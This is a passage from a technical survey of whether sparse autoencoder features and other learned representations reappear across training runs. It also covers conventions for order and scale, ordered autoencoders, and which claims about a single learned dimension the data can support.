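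The runs shared only 42% of their features. They shared 30% when the SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model. So reordering explains only part of the difference between runs.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal language, and this description scored 0.91 out of 1 on an automated test. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was 0.27. Even with nine runs to compare, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the others.

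In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia-160M and matched only the directions in D. The matched pairs had a mean similarity of about 0.80.

This figure cannot be compared with the 30%, because one is an average and the other is the share of features that pass a test. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. But the mean would also be almost 0.80 if a third of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, and then only a third would pass. Paulo and Belrose also required the rows of W to agree, and their 30% comes from a larger model and a dictionary eight times the size. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest similarity.

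The 42% result is a better comparison because it comes from the same model. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a threshold of 0.7. The gap could reflect a real difference in stability, but the different definitions could also account for much of it.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Small dictionaries tend to be more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features fell as the number of features grew, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across seeds in an SAE with only 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead compared SAEs of different sizes, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. In an SAE with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions had a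 match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

Peng and colleagues argue that differences between SAEs are compatible with a single set of true features. They extend the uniqueness result for sparse dictionaries described earlier. If the data are sufficiently varied and the true dictionary never needs more than K active features per input, any smaller dictionary that fits exactly needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. In practice, a dictionary is too small to contain every true feature, but they show that it is guaranteed to recover the most common ones. Different runs should then agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

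Song and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Matched pairs had a mean similarity of 0.51 among the rarest features and 0.96 among the most frequent. Runs can also disagree because the dictionary is too large. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 artificial ones, it recovered the true directions with a mean similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned directions could closely match the same true one, and the extra directions differed between runs.

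Feature stability also depends on k, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps active for each input. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a feature stable if its nearest direction in each of the other two runs had a similarity of at least 0.7. The share of stable features was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most features almost never activated, but only about 16% of the remaining features were stable.

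| Study | Model and dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same partner in both matchings, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Mean similarity of matched directions | 0.80 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, k = 64 | Nearest direction in both other runs, threshold 0.7 | 64% |

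The share of features that recur across seeds can vary widely between training recipes, even for the same model. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features. Fewer than 2% of the features were shared across three seeds by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, and fewer than 10% when the threshold applied to the directions alone. The stricter definition therefore cannot explain the whole gap from Lim and colleagues' 64%. Training time may explain some of the gap. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could clearly label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

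Jedryszek and Crook then added a penalty on large weights. The shared fraction rose to about 35% of the features still in use, but most features had stopped working. At k = 40, only about 1,700 remained. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' experiments, many ReLU features activated very rarely, which lowered the average stability. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each type of SAE uses its dictionary.

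### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs.

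Features varied widely around this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features activated less often than stable ones. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for their lower frequency, still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automated descriptions could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

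A feature may fail to reappear in another run because that run did not capture the same part of the activation space, or because it represented that part with different directions. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that the unstable features span. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features explained another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did.

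This pattern suggests mixing rather than reordering. For example, the rotation from the previous section, whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2, turns four perpendicular directions into four new ones that span the same space. None of the new directions has a similarity above 0.5 with any of the originals, so all four features would count as unstable under any permutation.

Sparsity usually rules out such a rotation, because an input with one active feature would need all four of the new directions. It is less effective when many features share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 artificial features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any sum of features from the plane also lies in the plane,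 so a few well-placed directions can reproduce it even if they are not the true ones.

The real subspaces are much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features of GPT-2 spread over about 60% of its 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The near-perfect agreement is stronger evidence because it also holds when fewer main directions are compared. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support mixing as one mechanism but do not prove that it causes every unstable feature.

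Crowding alone does not make features interchangeable. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because many similar directions seem to leave more room for rotation. Accidental matches with a neighbour do not explain the result. At k = 64, a stable feature's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match and at most 0.03 with those of the second-best. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of the dictionaries at random, no pair reached the 0.7 threshold.

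### Stable directions with unstable coefficients

All the measures in the table compare weights. Two SAEs could have the same dictionary and still describe an input with different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require both to agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs satisfy

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z

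for some signed permutation Π, where ε_D and ε_z are error tolerances. The signs are necessary because some of their SAEs allow negative coefficients.

Their impossibility theorem shows that a fixed dictionary is not enough. There is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active features has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The main idea needs only four directions in a plane:

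d₁ = (1, 0)  
d₂ = (0, 1)  
d₃ = (2, 1)/√5  
d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5 d₃ + √5 d₄. Each sum uses two features, and the two sums have no features in common.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training finds them. In the proof, all the directions lie in a subspace of k dimensions, whereas the directions in real dictionaries span many more. Nelson and colleagues state in their abstract that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. That claim depends on experiments, because the theorem assumes a fixed dictionary.

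Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the coefficients are nearly identifiable. The main condition concerns the features that are active on either of two inputs. For any vector v that uses only those features,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

If δ is below 1, D cannot map a non-zero v to zero, so two such codes cannot describe the same point, which the spark condition also guarantees. No δ below 1 works for the four directions above. The two descriptions of (3, 3) differ by (3, 3, −√5, −√5), which D maps to zero although its squared length is 28.

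The theorem also requires features to occur in varied combinations and with varied coefficients. If the other conditions stay fixed, ε_D and ε_z approach zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues began to check the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that one of the original assumptions about variety was too weak. A stronger assumption repaired the proof without changing the conclusion.

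This guarantee is more relevant to real SAEs than the dictionary-learning theorem described earlier, which Song and colleagues use to explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent. For 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, that theorem's sufficient set contains more than 10¹⁹⁴ codes. Fewer may be enough, but no training set could contain that many. Nelson and colleagues' main condition applies only to combinations of features that occur.

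They measured both kinds of stability with SAEs of exactly this size. On Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs had a mean matched similarity of 0.813. After matching the features between runs, they compared which ones were active on each input. The overlap (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) averaged only 0.398. With 40 active features in each run, that is about 23 in common. An SAE's dictionary can therefore be fairly stable even though a second run would replace almost half the features active on a typical input.

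Nelson and colleagues tried to improve this with three successive variants. The first selects the largest coefficients by absolute value, which allows negative ones. The second adds a training penalty that encourages the condition on lengths. The third also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. In each cell below, the first number is the mean similarity of matched directions and the second is the overlap of active features.

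| SAE | Synthetic data with random directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| With length penalty | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

The last variant was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but on real activations it was less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE by both measures, even though it reconstructed them better. The simplest change, allowing negative coefficients, worked best on Pythia-160M.

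The synthetic test was unusually favourable to the new variants. Its true coefficients were negative as often as positive, so an ordinary TopK SAE needed two opposite directions for each feature. The data were also exact combinations of 4,096 directions, and the last variant's reconstruction error fell to 0.001. On Pythia-160M the error was 0.148. The theorem's guarantee tightens only as the error approaches zero, so it may be too loose to tell us much about this model. Nelson and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of optimisation, but they acknowledge that their SAEs may also be too small, in which case a better optimiser would not be enough.

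### Removing the same feature in two runs

A researcher who removes a feature to change a model's behaviour needs the matching feature from another run to have the same effect. Li tested this with ReLU SAEs trained on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a model of images and text. For each matched pair, Li removed one feature and measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with the matching feature from the other run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

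The share of pairs that passed was 12% for a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% for a late layer of SigLIP and 70% for a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many features. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed. In the middle DINOv2 layer, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 failed despite their similar weights.

The contribution of a feature depends on its coefficient as well as its direction. At the layer where the SAE operates, the squared difference between the contributions of two matched features, relative to the first, is

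1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their coefficients across inputs, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. Suppose the directions are identical and the coefficients are equally large, so c = r = 1. If ρ is 0.8, the result is 0.4, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 (half the size, squared). Predictions based on this formula were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

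Li also tested whether several features from one run could replace a single feature from the other. A weighted sum of all the second run's features, fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution, passed the test for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting. If the runs differed only by a fixed linear mixing of their coefficients, this replacement should have worked. Li's SAEs learned from only 4,000 images and were of a different type from Gerasimov and colleagues', so the results do not contradict each other directly. But two runs can cover the same subspace while their features activate on such different inputs that no fixed mixture converts one set into the other.

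## Conventions and assumptions that fix order and scale

Matching aligns two codes after training. Researchers can also put every code into a standard form, for example by scaling each coordinate to unit variance and sorting the coordinates by some rule. The standard form is a convention if it only picks one of many equivalent codes, and so adds no information about the latents. An assumption or a measurement can be wrong, because it excludes codes that the data alone would allow.

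### Picking one code from an equivalent set

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, makes this distinction precise for statistical models in economics. Two settings of a model's unknowns are equivalent if an invertible transformation turns one into the other while preserving the whole model, including its assumptions. A normalisation selects exactly one setting from each set of equivalent settings. Gao proves that this never changes what the data can determine. If a quantity differs between equivalent settings, the data could not determine it before the normalisation and still cannot afterwards, even though the software prints a single number.

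The same rule can be a convention in one model and an assumption in another. In the example of the vertically moving body from the section on units, a learner that does not know the strength of gravity can scale the heights to unit variance and adjust its value for gravity to match. But if its law already contains the number 9.8, the heights have to be in metres. Requiring unit variance then assumes that their standard deviation is exactly one metre, which is probably false.

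Economists have made this mistake with children's skills, according to Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*. Skills have no natural unit, so studies commonly set the scale of one test to 1 in every period. They also fit a function that predicts later skill from current skill and parental investment. If that function is linear in logarithms, a new unit for skill changes only its constant term. Some other functions cannot absorb the change. Suppose the true rule is

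next skill = 0.5 × skill + 0.5 × investment

and the learner knows that the two weights add up to 1. One child has skill 4 and investment 2, another has skill 2 and investment 4, and both reach skill 3. Now measure skill in months instead of years, so that the skills become 48 and 24 and both children reach 36. The first child's data require a weight on skill of 0.74, and the second child's require 1.6, so no single weight fits.

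This rule is a special case of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Freyberger shows that the usual scale restrictions bias the estimates for CES functions. Changing one test's units from years to months can then change the estimated effect of parental investment and lead to ineffective recommendations.

### Conventions on scale

Scaling to unit variance means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This doesn't fix the sign, and it makes the unit depend on the dataset. If heights have a standard deviation of 1 metre in one set of videos and 2 metres in another, a ball 3 metres above the average height gets the value 3 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Values from two runs are therefore comparable only if both runs use the same data for the scaling.

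Factor analysts often set one reference loading to 1 instead. In a model of test scores, the factor then takes its unit and direction from the chosen test. The method fails if that test does not depend on the factor, and it works poorly if the dependence is weak. For example, loadings of (0.01, 0.5) become (1, 50), while the almost identical (0.02, 0.5) become (1, 25). Scaling each pair to length 1 gives about (0.02, 1) and (0.04, 1), which are still close together. Gao describes the same distortion in models of yes-or-no choices. Researchers using those models sometimes cap the rescaled coefficients, which turns the convention into an assumption because it excludes every case where the reference coefficient is relatively small.

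A rule about signs can also be either. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use a model from educational testing in which the chance that language model i answers question j correctly depends on the score

aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ

where θᵢ is the model's ability, aⱼ is how strongly the question separates able from less able models, and bⱼ is how easy it is. Multiplying all abilities by −2 and dividing every aⱼ by −2 leaves the scores unchanged. Requiring one particular aⱼ to be positive would be a convention, provided it isn't zero, because we can always reverse the ability axis to achieve it. Qu and colleagues require every aⱼ to be non-negative. This is an assumption, and a question with a wrong answer key could violate it, since abler models would fail it more often.

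With the sign fixed, the ranking of the models by ability no longer depends on the unit. Qu and colleagues' theorem also covers the ranking of questions by bⱼ, but this ranking depends on where the ability scale has its zero. For two questions with a = (1, 2) and b = (0, −1), subtracting 2 from every ability and changing b to (2, 3) gives the same scores but makes the second question rank as easier instead of the first.

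Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σᵢ zᵢ to the reconstruction error, need a convention on scale for training to work. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the coefficients zᵢ and lengthening the directions to match. With λ = 0.1, a coefficient of 3 on a direction of length 1 adds 0.3 to the loss, but a coefficient of 0.03 on a direction 100 times longer adds only 0.003. Without the convention, the loss has no minimum and the penalty stops encouraging sparsity. Giving every direction length 1 prevents this.

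The choice of equal lengths can affect the results here. If one direction had length 2 and the rest had length 1, its feature would incur half the penalty for the same contribution, and training would favour it. Penalising zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ instead, where dᵢ is the direction, removes the problem because this product does not change when the feature is rescaled. Gao gives the general rule that anything added after a normalisation, such as a penalty or a prior, must take the same value for equivalent settings, or the normalisation will affect the results.

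### Conventions on order

Sorting coordinates by variance gives an order that depends on their units. If a ball's height has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and its velocity has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, velocity comes first. Measuring height in centimetres instead changes its standard deviation to 50, so height comes first.

| Unit of height | Variance of height | Variance of velocity (m/s) | First in the order |
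|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.25 | 4 | Velocity |
| Centimetres | 2,500 | 4 | Height |

Someone who has already scaled every coordinate to unit variance cannot sort by variance at all, because all the coordinates tie.

Sorting features by how often they are active gives an order that doesn't depend on their scale, since multiplying a coefficient by a positive constant never changes whether it is zero. The order still depends on the data, so a feature for legal language would rank higher in a collection of contracts than in one of recipes. Near-ties also take a lot of data to resolve. If two features are active on 1.00% and 1.01% of tokens, it takes about 8 million tokens for the difference to reach two standard errors, assuming independent observations.

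Sorting features by frequency is also less reliable than matching them. If the second of two runs lacks the first run's fifth most frequent feature but otherwise agrees with it, every later feature moves up one place, and comparing by position pairs each of them with the wrong feature. The Hungarian algorithm would still pair them correctly.

### Training for an order

A linear autoencoder with K units finds the K-dimensional subspace that preserves the most variance, but it can describe that subspace with any set of axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the axes in order of variance, greatest first. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) showed how to make an autoencoder do the same. At each training step, nested dropout draws a random number b and sets all units after the first b to zero, so the first b units have to reconstruct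 the input without the others.

Suppose the data vary in two perpendicular directions, with variances of 9 and 1. When both units are active, any pair of axes gives a perfect reconstruction. When only the first is active and its axis is at an angle φ to the direction with variance 9, the average squared error is

1 + 8 sin²φ

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 5 at 45 degrees and 9 at 90 degrees, where the two components have swapped places. Training therefore favours the correct direction for the first unit as long as b = 1 has positive probability.

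The argument extends to K units because the principal components minimise the error for every b at once, so any solution with the lowest average error must do the same. The first unit must therefore give the best one-unit reconstruction, and the first two together must give the best two-unit reconstruction. The second unit must supply the difference between these reconstructions, which is the second principal component, and the same reasoning applies to each later unit.

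Multiplying a unit's code by a constant and dividing its decoder direction by the same constant still leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rippel and colleagues exclude this rescaling by requiring the decoder directions to be perpendicular and of length 1. They state that the solution is then unique, but it is unique only up to sign, because reversing both a code and its direction gives the same reconstruction. The variances must also be distinct. If both were 9 in the example, the error would be 9 at every angle, leaving the order and the axes undetermined.

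Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, acknowledge both exceptions. They instead obtain the same order by penalising large weights more heavily for later units. After training, the lightly penalised units encode the directions with the most variance.

With both methods, gradient descent soon finds the right subspace but then takes a long time to rotate the axes into place, while the reconstruction error barely changes. The rotation is slower when the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the loss is larger. For their unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on this ratio, which is about 580 for variances of 10, 9, …, 1 and about 6,200 for variances of 20, 19, …, 1. They also propose an update rule that rotates the axes directly, which was much faster in their experiments.

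Another problem with nested dropout is that it rarely trains the late units. With one distribution that Rippel and colleagues use, the 100th unit is active in about 3 of every 100,000 steps. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each early unit once it has settled and continues training the rest. *σ-PCA* (2023) points out that this can take a lot of computation when there are many components.

### Ordered sparse autoencoders

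Matryoshka SAEs apply a similar idea to sparse dictionaries. They divide the features into a few nested groups and train the smaller groups to reconstruct the input by themselves. This determines the order of the groups but not the order of features within a group. For 100 features in five blocks of 20, the number of equivalent orders falls from about 10¹⁵⁸ to about 10⁹².

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, treat each feature as its own group. Their Ordered SAE averages the loss over all possible cut-off points, so each position in the list has a different role.

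Their theorem concerns data that are exact sparse combinations of a dictionary satisfying the spark condition, which leaves only permutation and rescaling undetermined. Each further assumption is meant to remove part of this freedom:

| Assumption | Freedom it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Every direction has length 1 | Scale, apart from the sign |
| Coefficients are non-negative | Sign |
| Features differ in frequency | Order |

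The theorem as stated permits equal frequencies. But swapping two equally frequent features preserves the frequency order, so ties stay unordered.

Different frequencies alone do not fix the order of features, because the loss also depends on the size of each feature's contribution. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together. One is active on 60% of inputs with coefficient 1, and the other on 40% with coefficient 3. Dropping the first feature adds 0.6 × 1² = 0.6 to the average loss, while dropping the second adds 0.4 × 3² = 3.6, so training puts the rarer feature first.

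A wrong dictionary can even have a lower loss than the true one. Suppose both coefficients are 1, the directions are 60 degrees apart, and training keeps only the first unit 90% of the time. The true dictionary then has an average loss of at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while a single direction halfway between the two, used for every input, has a loss of 0.25. PCA avoids this problem because its best single direction always belongs to its best pair. The theorem would need further assumptions to exclude such cases.

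Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, but all had coefficients from the same distribution. This setup favours ordering features by frequency. They measured order agreement by matching the learned features to the true ones and calculating the rank correlation between their positions.

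| SAE | Order agreement with the truth | Similarity to the true directions | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.016 | 0.479 | 0.572 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.119 | 0.502 | 0.538 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.054 | 0.480 | 0.531 |
| Ordered | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.664 |

The Ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised its designers because an ordering restricts the possible solutions. In a second test on smaller artificial dictionaries, it again recovered more of the order (about 0.5 at best). However, its directions were no more accurate than those of the best alternatives, and its reconstruction error was higher.

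In tests with 4,096 features on Gemma-2 2B, a language model from Google, the Ordered SAE's order agreement between runs reached almost 0.8. For the Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups, agreement was near zero within the first group of 128 features and about 0.5 over longer stretches. But the Ordered SAE's directions were less similar between runs on average than those of the Matryoshka SAEs. Its early features were more stable than theirs, but its late ones were much less stable.

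Late features may have received too little training. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of Ordered SAEs on the smaller Pythia-70M, using different text collections but the same starting weights. Order agreement was close to 1, which they suspect is partly because the late features had hardly moved from where they started. These pairs are therefore weak evidence of whether training finds an order. Comparisons between different seeds are better evidence because those runs did not share a starting point.

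### Labels, interventions and calibrated measurements

A convention can make two codes comparable, but outside information is needed to tell which coordinate is the red ball's height or how many units make a metre. Suppose an encoder has recovered k latents exactly, up to permutation and rescaling, and someone supplies the true values of all k latents for a few inputs.

One labelled example is not enough to fix the order and scale of the coordinates. If the red ball is at 2 metres, the blue ball is at 5 metres and the code is (500, −2), the first coordinate could be the blue height times 100 or the red height times 250. A second example usually removes the ambiguity. Suppose the red ball is now at 3 metres, the blue ball is at 4 metres and the code is (400, −3). The red height has been multiplied by 1.5 and the blue height by 0.8, and these ratios do not depend on units. The first coordinate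 has also been multiplied by 0.8, so it is the blue height in centimetres. The second is the red height in metres with the sign reversed.

Two examples are enough to fix the order and scale of k latents, for any k, if no value is zero and no two latents change by the same ratio between the examples. If the code may also have unknown offsets, a third example is necessary, because only ratios of differences are then independent of the choice of scale and offset.

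An intervention can identify a coordinate without any labels. If someone moves only the red ball upwards, the coordinate that changes must be its height. The size of the push is needed only to fix the unit. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* uses this kind of information, with each experiment labelled by the latents it altered. These labels identify the latents but not their units, because a separate diagonal matrix of scales can absorb any change of unit.

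| Information, without noise | To name all k coordinates | To fix all k separate units |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with all k true values | 2, or 3 with unknown offsets | The same examples |
| Pushes to one known latent each, of unknown size | k − 1 | Not possible |
| Pushes to one known latent each, of known size and direction | k − 1 | k |
| Calibrated non-zero values of coordinates already named | Not applicable | k, or 2k with unknown offsets |

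The last coordinate can be identified without a push, since only one candidate remains. Fewer pushes are needed if each can move several known latents at once. Each latent can then have its own pattern of moving and staying still, and n pushes allow 2ⁿ patterns, so three are enough for eight latents. If all the coordinates must use the same unit of length, one known length fixes every scale.

None of this carries over from image to image if look-alike objects can swap places in the code. The labels then have to identify the objects in each image separately.

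Real codes are noisy and imperfect, so they need more labels. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) predict each labelled latent from all the coordinates, with a penalty that favours using only one, and then choose the best one-to-one pairing. They prove that the number of labelled examples sufficient for a correct pairing with high probability grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents. By their formula, the number sufficient for a 95% chance of a fully correct pairing is about 1.8 times as large for 1,000 latents as for 10, if the relations are linear and the noise is the same. The proof requires correlations between coordinates to be below about 0.07, but the method also worked with stronger correlations in their experiments.

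They tested it on codes from four existing encoders. For three of these, the table shows the share of latents that their linear version paired with the wrong coordinate and how well the paired coordinates predicted the latents.

| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R² with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, synthetic | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
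| iVAE, synthetic | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered images | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| iVAE, rendered images | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

On the synthetic data, 20 labels were enough to pair DMS-VAE's coordinates with the latents correctly, while iVAE still had some pairing errors with 1,000. With 10,000 labels, iVAE's pairing was also correct, but its R² reached only 0.28. Labels can show which coordinate best matches a latent, but pairing and rescaling cannot fix a coordinate that represents the latent poorly.

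## What can be read from a single learned dimension

Suppose an encoder trained on the video of the two balls returns eight numbers for an image, and the seventh is 4.2. We can use this number to draw a conclusion about the balls only if we would draw the same conclusion from any of the many equally good codes that training could have produced.

### A test for claims about the underlying variables

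The argument has three premises:

1. The data and the assumptions behind the training method leave a set A of transformations undetermined. If a code fits, so does every code that a transformation in A turns it into.
2. The data give no reason to prefer one of these codes to another.
3. If a claim about the underlying variables is true according to one code and false according to another that fits equally well, the data do not support the claim.

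A code therefore supports a claim about the underlying variables only if the claim stays true under every transformation in A. A claim that fails this test may still be true. For example, the code might happen to be in metres, but we cannot establish that from the data.

Measurement theorists apply a similar test to ordinary scales. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) call a statement meaningful in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* if its truth or falsity stays the same under the transformations that its scales allow, applied to each scale independently. Saying that one temperature is twice another is not meaningful in this sense, because 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same temperatures in Celsius are about 26.7 and 4.4, a ratio of six. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as the claim that someone weighs 1,000 times as much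 as a year ago, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

For learned codes, Xi and Bloem-Reddy define a task as a rule that selects points in the latent space and computes a result from them. They call a task identifiable if equivalent models always give the same result. Suppose two laboratories have equivalent models, but one encodes the balls' heights in metres and the other in decimetres. If both set the heights to (2, 5) in their codes and generate an image, the images differ. If both instead encode the same photograph and decode it, they get the same image, because the selected point changes with the code's units.

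### Seven claims about a code

The table applies the test to seven typical claims.

| Claim | Main threat | What can rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| Some dimension tracks a ball's height | Mixing of latents | An assumption that excludes mixing |
| Dimension 7 tracks the red ball's height | Permutation | Labelled examples, or a push to the red ball |
| Dimension 3 is more active than dimension 5 | Separate rescaling | A shared unit, or a comparison with each dimension's usual range |
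| This value doubled | Offset | A natural zero, or a claim about differences |
| Zero means absent | Offset or mixing | A natural zero and a check for missed cases |
| A positive value means more | Sign flip | One change in a known direction |
| Adding 5 is a large intervention | Rescaling | A step measured against the dimension's own spread |

The claim that some learned dimension tracks a ball's height remains true under permutation and rescaling. Permutation changes only which dimension tracks the height, and rescaling changes only the unit. A rotation can make the claim false because it mixes latents. If the balls look alike and can swap places in the code from one image to the next, the claim holds only within a single image.

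In the statement "dimension 7 tracks the red ball's height", the number 7 has no meaning outside the particular learned code. We can replace "dimension 7" with a description, such as "the dimension that changes when someone raises only the red ball", which still refers to the same latent if the code is reordered.

**"Dimension 3 is more active than dimension 5."** If activity is measured by the size of the values, a change of units can reverse the order, as it did when height and velocity were sorted by variance. Dividing each value by its dimension's standard deviation removes the units, but the claim is then about distance from zero relative to the usual spread. For example, a velocity of 3 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2 becomes 1.5, while a height of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 4, so the height now ranks higher. If "more active" means "non-zero more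 often", as it often does for sparse autoencoders, rescaling has no effect.

We can say that a learned value doubled only if its dimension has a fixed zero. A rise from 10 to 20 is a doubling in any unit, but adding an offset of 30 makes it a rise from 40 to 50. Position on a spring has a natural zero, which rules out such an offset. Without a natural zero, we can still compare differences, for example by saying that the second rise was twice the first. Roberts and colleagues overlook this when they say that a 10% larger temperature decrease may be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Decreases of 1.1 and 1 degrees Celsius are 1.98 and 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so the first is 10% larger on both scales because the offset cancels.

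If a separate nonlinear function may stretch each dimension, ratios of differences can change too, and so can the order of two averages. The heights 1, 2 and 6 have a lower average than 3, 3 and 4, but their cubes have a higher one (75 against about 39). The medians keep their order, at 2 and 3 before cubing and 8 and 27 after.

A zero does not always mean that a concept is absent. Rescaling leaves zero in place, but an offset moves it. Sparse autoencoders also have a problem called feature absorption, which *SAEBench* (2025) illustrates with concepts such as "pig" and "mammal". Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate code would activate both features for a pig. The autoencoder can activate just one by adding the mammal direction to the pig feature and keeping the mammal feature at zero for pigs. If codes are written as (mammal, pig), the code for a pig changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), while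 the code for other mammals stays at (1, 0).

Absorption mixes the true features linearly, because the new mammal coefficient is the old one minus the pig coefficient. The reconstruction is unchanged, and the penalty on active features is lower for the mixture than for the true code. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this pattern in a small artificial example and proves that absorption lowers the training loss there. According to *SAEBench*, a feature for words starting with S in a language model might be active on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

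A feature can be correct on most inputs and still miss every occurrence of its concept. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a feature that is never active is correct 99% of the time. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore measures recall, the share of a concept's occurrences on which the matching feature is active, and precision, the share of the feature's activations on which the concept is present. It uses artificial data in which the true concepts are known, whereas for real activations someone has to label the concept first.

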